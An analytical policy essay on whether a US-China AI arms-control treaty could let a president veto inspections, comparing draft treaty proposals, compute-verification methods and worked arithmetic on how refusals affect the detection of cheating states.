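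The Senate accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention before the section 307 veto existed, which weakens this claim. Senators also worry about cheating abroad, not just secrets at home. Opponents of the test ban argued that the United States could not reliably catch cheats. An AI treaty that let China refuse any inspection would invite the same objection, so a mutual veto could lose votes as well as win them.

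Public opinion might make it somewhat easier for senators to accept inspections. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But the question was about speed, and people who want slower development may still dislike the idea of Chinese inspectors in Texas.

A President could avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, but partners would then worry that the next President might withdraw. Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Barack Obama had never submitted to the Senate as a treaty. If the United States left an AI agreement in the same way, a partner that had already opened its data centers could not take back what inspectors had learned.

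### The case that partners would refuse

A veto worded like section 307 could cover most of the companies that an AI treaty is about, even those without a defense contract. It could keep inspectors out of the handful of sites where companies train the most capable models, leaving them the least important sites, whereas a chemical veto might keep them out of a few secret hangars among thousands of ordinary plants.

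Rivals would also claim the same right, as India did after section 307 became law. In an AI treaty, China could insist on equal treatment and would have a strong case for it. American negotiators would then have to decide whether protecting their own sites was worth losing access to Chinese ones. The United States has usually been the party demanding more access to other countries, so it might be the first to reject a veto that everyone could use.

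A country cheating on an AI treaty could gain a great deal from a short delay in inspections. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the US paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If that is roughly right, a government that kept its promise while a rival refused inspections could lose its lead while diplomats argued about the refusal. A country cheating on a chemical weapons treaty gains much less from six months, because the other side still has its conventional and nuclear forces.

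Distrust would make a veto harder to accept. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject a system in which each side volunteers its chips for monitoring. A veto would be close to such a system because it would give each side control over what the other could see. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues more generally that AI arms control will fail without a way to check commitments.

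A treaty with nearly 200 members can survive the embarrassment of one refused inspection. If an AI treaty depended mainly on the United States and China, an American refusal could quickly lead to a Chinese one, and inspections might stop altogether. That risk gives both countries a reason to refuse rarely, but also a reason not to sign until the treaty limits refusals.

Partners would have more reason to reject a veto if the treaty restricts training. If it only sets up hotlines and shared testing standards, they would have little reason to object, and a President would have few inspections to refuse.

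### What treaty proposals offer for sensitive sites

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed draft. The institute, an American group, expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at everything, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent that. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Anyone who owned computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

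Their draft uses more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities, rather than giving governments a veto. Military and intelligence sites would therefore still be checked, and the host country would get some protection without having to refuse an inspection.

Automated checks are the least developed part of the plan. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first, because reliable monitoring probably depends on it. They describe remote attestation, in which a chip proves facts about itself over a network, as being at an early stage. A sensitive site would therefore get the weaker kind of check, even though suspicion would probably be greatest there. They also accept that verification might leak secrets, but consider the risk worth taking.

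The draft's low limit on training makes even a small exemption dangerous. The classified hall in the earlier Virginia example has 2,000 chips, which is 125 times what the draft would allow outside monitoring if each chip equals an H100. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of its top speed, the hall could reach the banned level of 10^24 operations in about two weeks. Under a limit of 10^26, it would need almost four years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10^26 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Negotiators could therefore leave a room of that size closed to inspectors under the higher limit, but not under the draft's.

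Belfield proposed a more gradual plan for an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA. The agency would start with tests of models and shared safeguards, and would try out audits and inspections of data centers only in its fifth phase. A country would have to submit to the system before it could import the most advanced chips. That is a strong incentive for countries that buy their chips abroad, but it would do little to restrain the United States, which controls much of the supply.

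Both plans have ways to check compliance besides visits. Scher and colleagues would also use supply records, power consumption, satellites and other intelligence, whistleblowers, and interviews with researchers. A President who closed a building to inspectors could not stop another country from photographing its cooling towers, although the photographs would not show what the chips were computing.

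### Checks that could replace a visit

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed possible verification methods and concluded that most needed years of research. Their main reason for optimism was that physical inspection could often be used in place of technology that did not yet exist. A veto would remove that fallback by letting a country refuse inspections. The table gives their view of five methods.

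| Method | What it does | Entry to the site | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Confirms that declared chips stay where they are | Necessary | Usable immediately |
| Location checks by the chip | Times the chip's replies to distant servers to estimate where it is | Not necessary | Needed chips that resist tampering |
| Limits on network connections | Keeps small groups of chips from training a large model together | Necessary, but without access to code | Needed minor changes to existing technology |
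| Secure processor attached to the chip | Records or restricts what the chip does | Probably necessary for installation | One version was possible in under two years |
| Repeating part of the work elsewhere | Tests whether a company's records are true | Not necessary, but requires the company's code and data | Needed a data center that both sides trusted |

Location checks would help least with a classified data hall. They could confirm that 2,000 chips were in Virginia, but not what the chips were doing. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, the host could also fake the chip's location.

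Repeating the work at a shared data center would be worse for the host than an inspection, because the intelligence agency would have to send its code and data there. This method suits a commercial training run at the Texas site much better.

Limits on network connections look the most promising for secret work. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering text questions requires very little. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Sixteen such groups would hold the 2,000 chips in Virginia. One group alone would take more than seven months to perform 10^24 operations, which the whole hall could do in two weeks. Inspectors could check and seal the cables before the agency moved any secrets in, then return for short visits to confirm that the seals were intact.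 The host would still have to allow those visits, so this method reduces the need for physical access but doesn't eliminate it.

A secure processor could reveal more, for example by comparing the contents of a chip's memory with the work the owner declared. Its sealed case might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. But an intelligence agency would suspect that a foreign-designed device had been built to spy, and foreign inspectors would worry that an American-designed one gave false readings. The two countries would have to design or examine the device together, which could take longer than building it.

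A power meter could confirm the size of the Virginia hall, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings could reliably distinguish training from other work if a well-equipped government tried to fool the inspectors.

#### Progress since 2024

Research since then has produced more methods, but they are not yet ready for a hostile inspection. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification, using chips, separate monitoring devices and people, so that a cheat who defeated one would still face the others. They too warned that much of the technology still had to be built or tested against serious attempts to break it.

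On November 24, 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compares oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and monitoring of the infrastructure as ways for the two countries to check each other's promises. They concluded that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, as well as talks with officials and companies. The joint authorship doesn't commit either government, but it is encouraging because each side would be hard to persuade to accept a check that only the other had helped design.

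Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compared AI with a problem from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart without opening them, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argued that no equivalent test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

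That is a serious problem for a treaty that bans dangerous abilities. A treaty that limits the amount of computing is easier to check, because chips, cables and electricity are physical things that inspectors can count or measure. Negotiators who want to protect secret sites therefore have a reason to prefer limits on computing, even though the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

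### What a refusal would reveal

Partners could also treat a refusal as evidence. How much it told them would depend on how often honest governments refused too.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an international agency makes 1,000 requests to inspect, 5 percent of them to states that are cheating. That is 50 requests to cheats and 950 to honest states. If 90 percent of the cheats refuse, they account for 45 refusals.

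If only 2 percent of honest states refuse, they add 19 refusals to the 45 from cheats, for a total of 64. There is then about a 70 percent chance that a state that refuses is cheating, which would give its partners good reason to act.

If refusing becomes normal and 60 percent of honest states do it, they add 570 refusals. Cheats then account for 45 of the 615 refusals, so the chance that a refusing state is cheating falls to about 7 percent. That is barely higher than the starting 5 percent, so partners learn almost nothing from a refusal. A refusal is already more likely to come from an honest state than from a cheat once more than about 4.7 percent of honest states refuse.

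A veto that states can use without consequences reduces detection even more. Suppose there are 50 cheats, and inspectors catch 80 percent of those whose sites they reach. If every state admits inspectors, they catch 40. If 45 cheats refuse, inspectors reach only five and catch four. The detection rate falls from 80 percent to 8 percent, however rarely honest states refuse.

Suspicion would be higher at the start of a real challenge inspection, because governments would not choose sites at random. Suppose 30 percent of the states that received a request were cheating. If 2 percent of honest states refused inspections, a state that refused would have a 95 percent chance of being a cheater. If 60 percent of honest states refused, the chance would be 39 percent. That is still alarming, but a government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could say that the suspect was probably innocent.

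This arithmetic is why the wording of a veto matters so much. A test as loose as "may pose a threat" would let honest governments refuse often, and each honest refusal would make a cheat's refusal look less suspicious. A strict test would still let a government refuse in the rare case of a real emergency, but its partners would be more suspicious when it did. An honest government might dislike that, but it could reduce the suspicion by offering other evidence.

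### Five possible terms

Negotiators could choose among at least five arrangements. Each government would sometimes be the host and sometimes the suspicious partner, so it would have to weigh both columns of gains and losses. The last column continues the example, in which inspectors catch 80 percent of the cheats they reach.

| Term | The host | Its partners | Cheats caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto, only managed access | Can cover equipment, but risks exposing a secret | Can enter every site, and must open their own | 80% |
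| Veto for listed rooms | Keeps those rooms closed, but reveals that they exist | See everything else, but could miss a violation in a listed room | 60% |
| Veto with substitute checks | Can refuse entry, but must supply other evidence | Always get some evidence, but depend on unproven methods | 53% |
| Veto that lets partners suspend their duties | Can refuse entry, but may lose the partners' restraint | Can protect themselves, but may end up without a treaty | 40% |
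| Unlimited veto | Keeps every secret, but cannot credibly demand access abroad | Get the same freedom to refuse, but almost no assurance | 8% |

The middle three figures depend on further assumptions. The figure for listed rooms is based on a quarter of cheats being able to fit the whole violation inside those rooms, where inspectors would miss it. With substitute checks, 90 percent of cheats are assumed to still refuse entry, but the checks catch half of those who do. The threat of suspension is assumed to cut the share of cheats who refuse from 90 percent to 50 percent. Different assumptions could easily change the order of these three, but an unlimited veto would stay last unless cheats seldom used it.

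#### No veto

Managed access without a veto would give partners the most assurance. It should protect most secrets while inspectors walk through a data center, but secrets become harder to protect when inspectors ask for logs or software. A treaty without a veto would need precise rules on computer access. Without those rules, officials would fear the first inspection and senators might reject the treaty.

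#### Listed rooms

A list works only if governments write it before anyone requests an inspection. Otherwise a host could add the suspected room on the day the request arrived. The cap on chips in listed rooms would have to depend on how much training the treaty banned.

Some agencies would object to revealing that a room exists. The United States can leave rooms undeclared under its agreement with the IAEA, but partners in an AI treaty could not easily allow this, because they would be looking for undeclared halls full of chips. As a compromise, the host might disclose the building and the number of chips, but not the agency or its work.

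#### Substitute checks

A host that refused entry would have to offer specific alternatives, such as power readings, sealed network limits and staff interviews, by a fixed deadline. A vague promise to satisfy inspectors "by other means" would lead to arguments while a training run continued. The treaty could also allow refusal only if the equipment for these measures was already in place, which would give governments a reason to pay for developing it.

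Partners could combine this term with a list of rooms that the host may close to inspectors. If a quarter of cheats hid in listed rooms and substitute checks caught half of those, overall detection would rise from 60 percent to about 73 percent. That is close to the rate without a veto, and the host would still keep people out of its most secret rooms. Washington and Beijing are most likely to agree on this combination, provided the checks work as well in practice as in the example.

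#### Suspension

A veto written into the treaty would make a refusal lawful, so partners could not suspend their own duties in response, as they usually can after a material breach. A suspension clause would let them do so.

The clause would also give cheats a reason to admit the inspectors, because if refusing brings the same punishment as getting caught, a cheat is better off hoping to be among the 20 percent the inspectors miss. In practice the partners would probably punish a refusal less severely than proven cheating, so some cheats would still refuse.

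If China refused an inspection and the United States resumed banned training in response, both countries would be back in the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. A safer treaty would let a partner suspend only its duty to admit inspectors from the country that refused, and would allow it to resume banned training only after further evidence of cheating. But this smaller penalty would do less to deter refusals.

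#### An unlimited veto

Some governments might still prefer to include the veto, because they care mainly about secrecy or want the prestige of a treaty without its limits, and they would lose little by it. European countries would have less reason to agree, since they have fewer leading developers to protect and would depend on inspections to learn what American and Chinese companies were doing. But they might not make the final decision. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first, although other countries could join later.

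#### Protecting the bargain from later laws

Partners in an AI treaty would remember that after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law letting the president refuse inspections. Even a clause forbidding domestic exceptions would give them little protection, because Congress could still override it in American law.

Partners could protect themselves better through timing. They could insist on seeing the implementing law before the treaty took effect, and delay opening their own data centers until Congress had passed it. They could also start with a few inspections in each country and add more only as both countries let inspectors in. If Congress later gave the President a veto, the other country could stop adding sites before it had opened its most sensitive ones.
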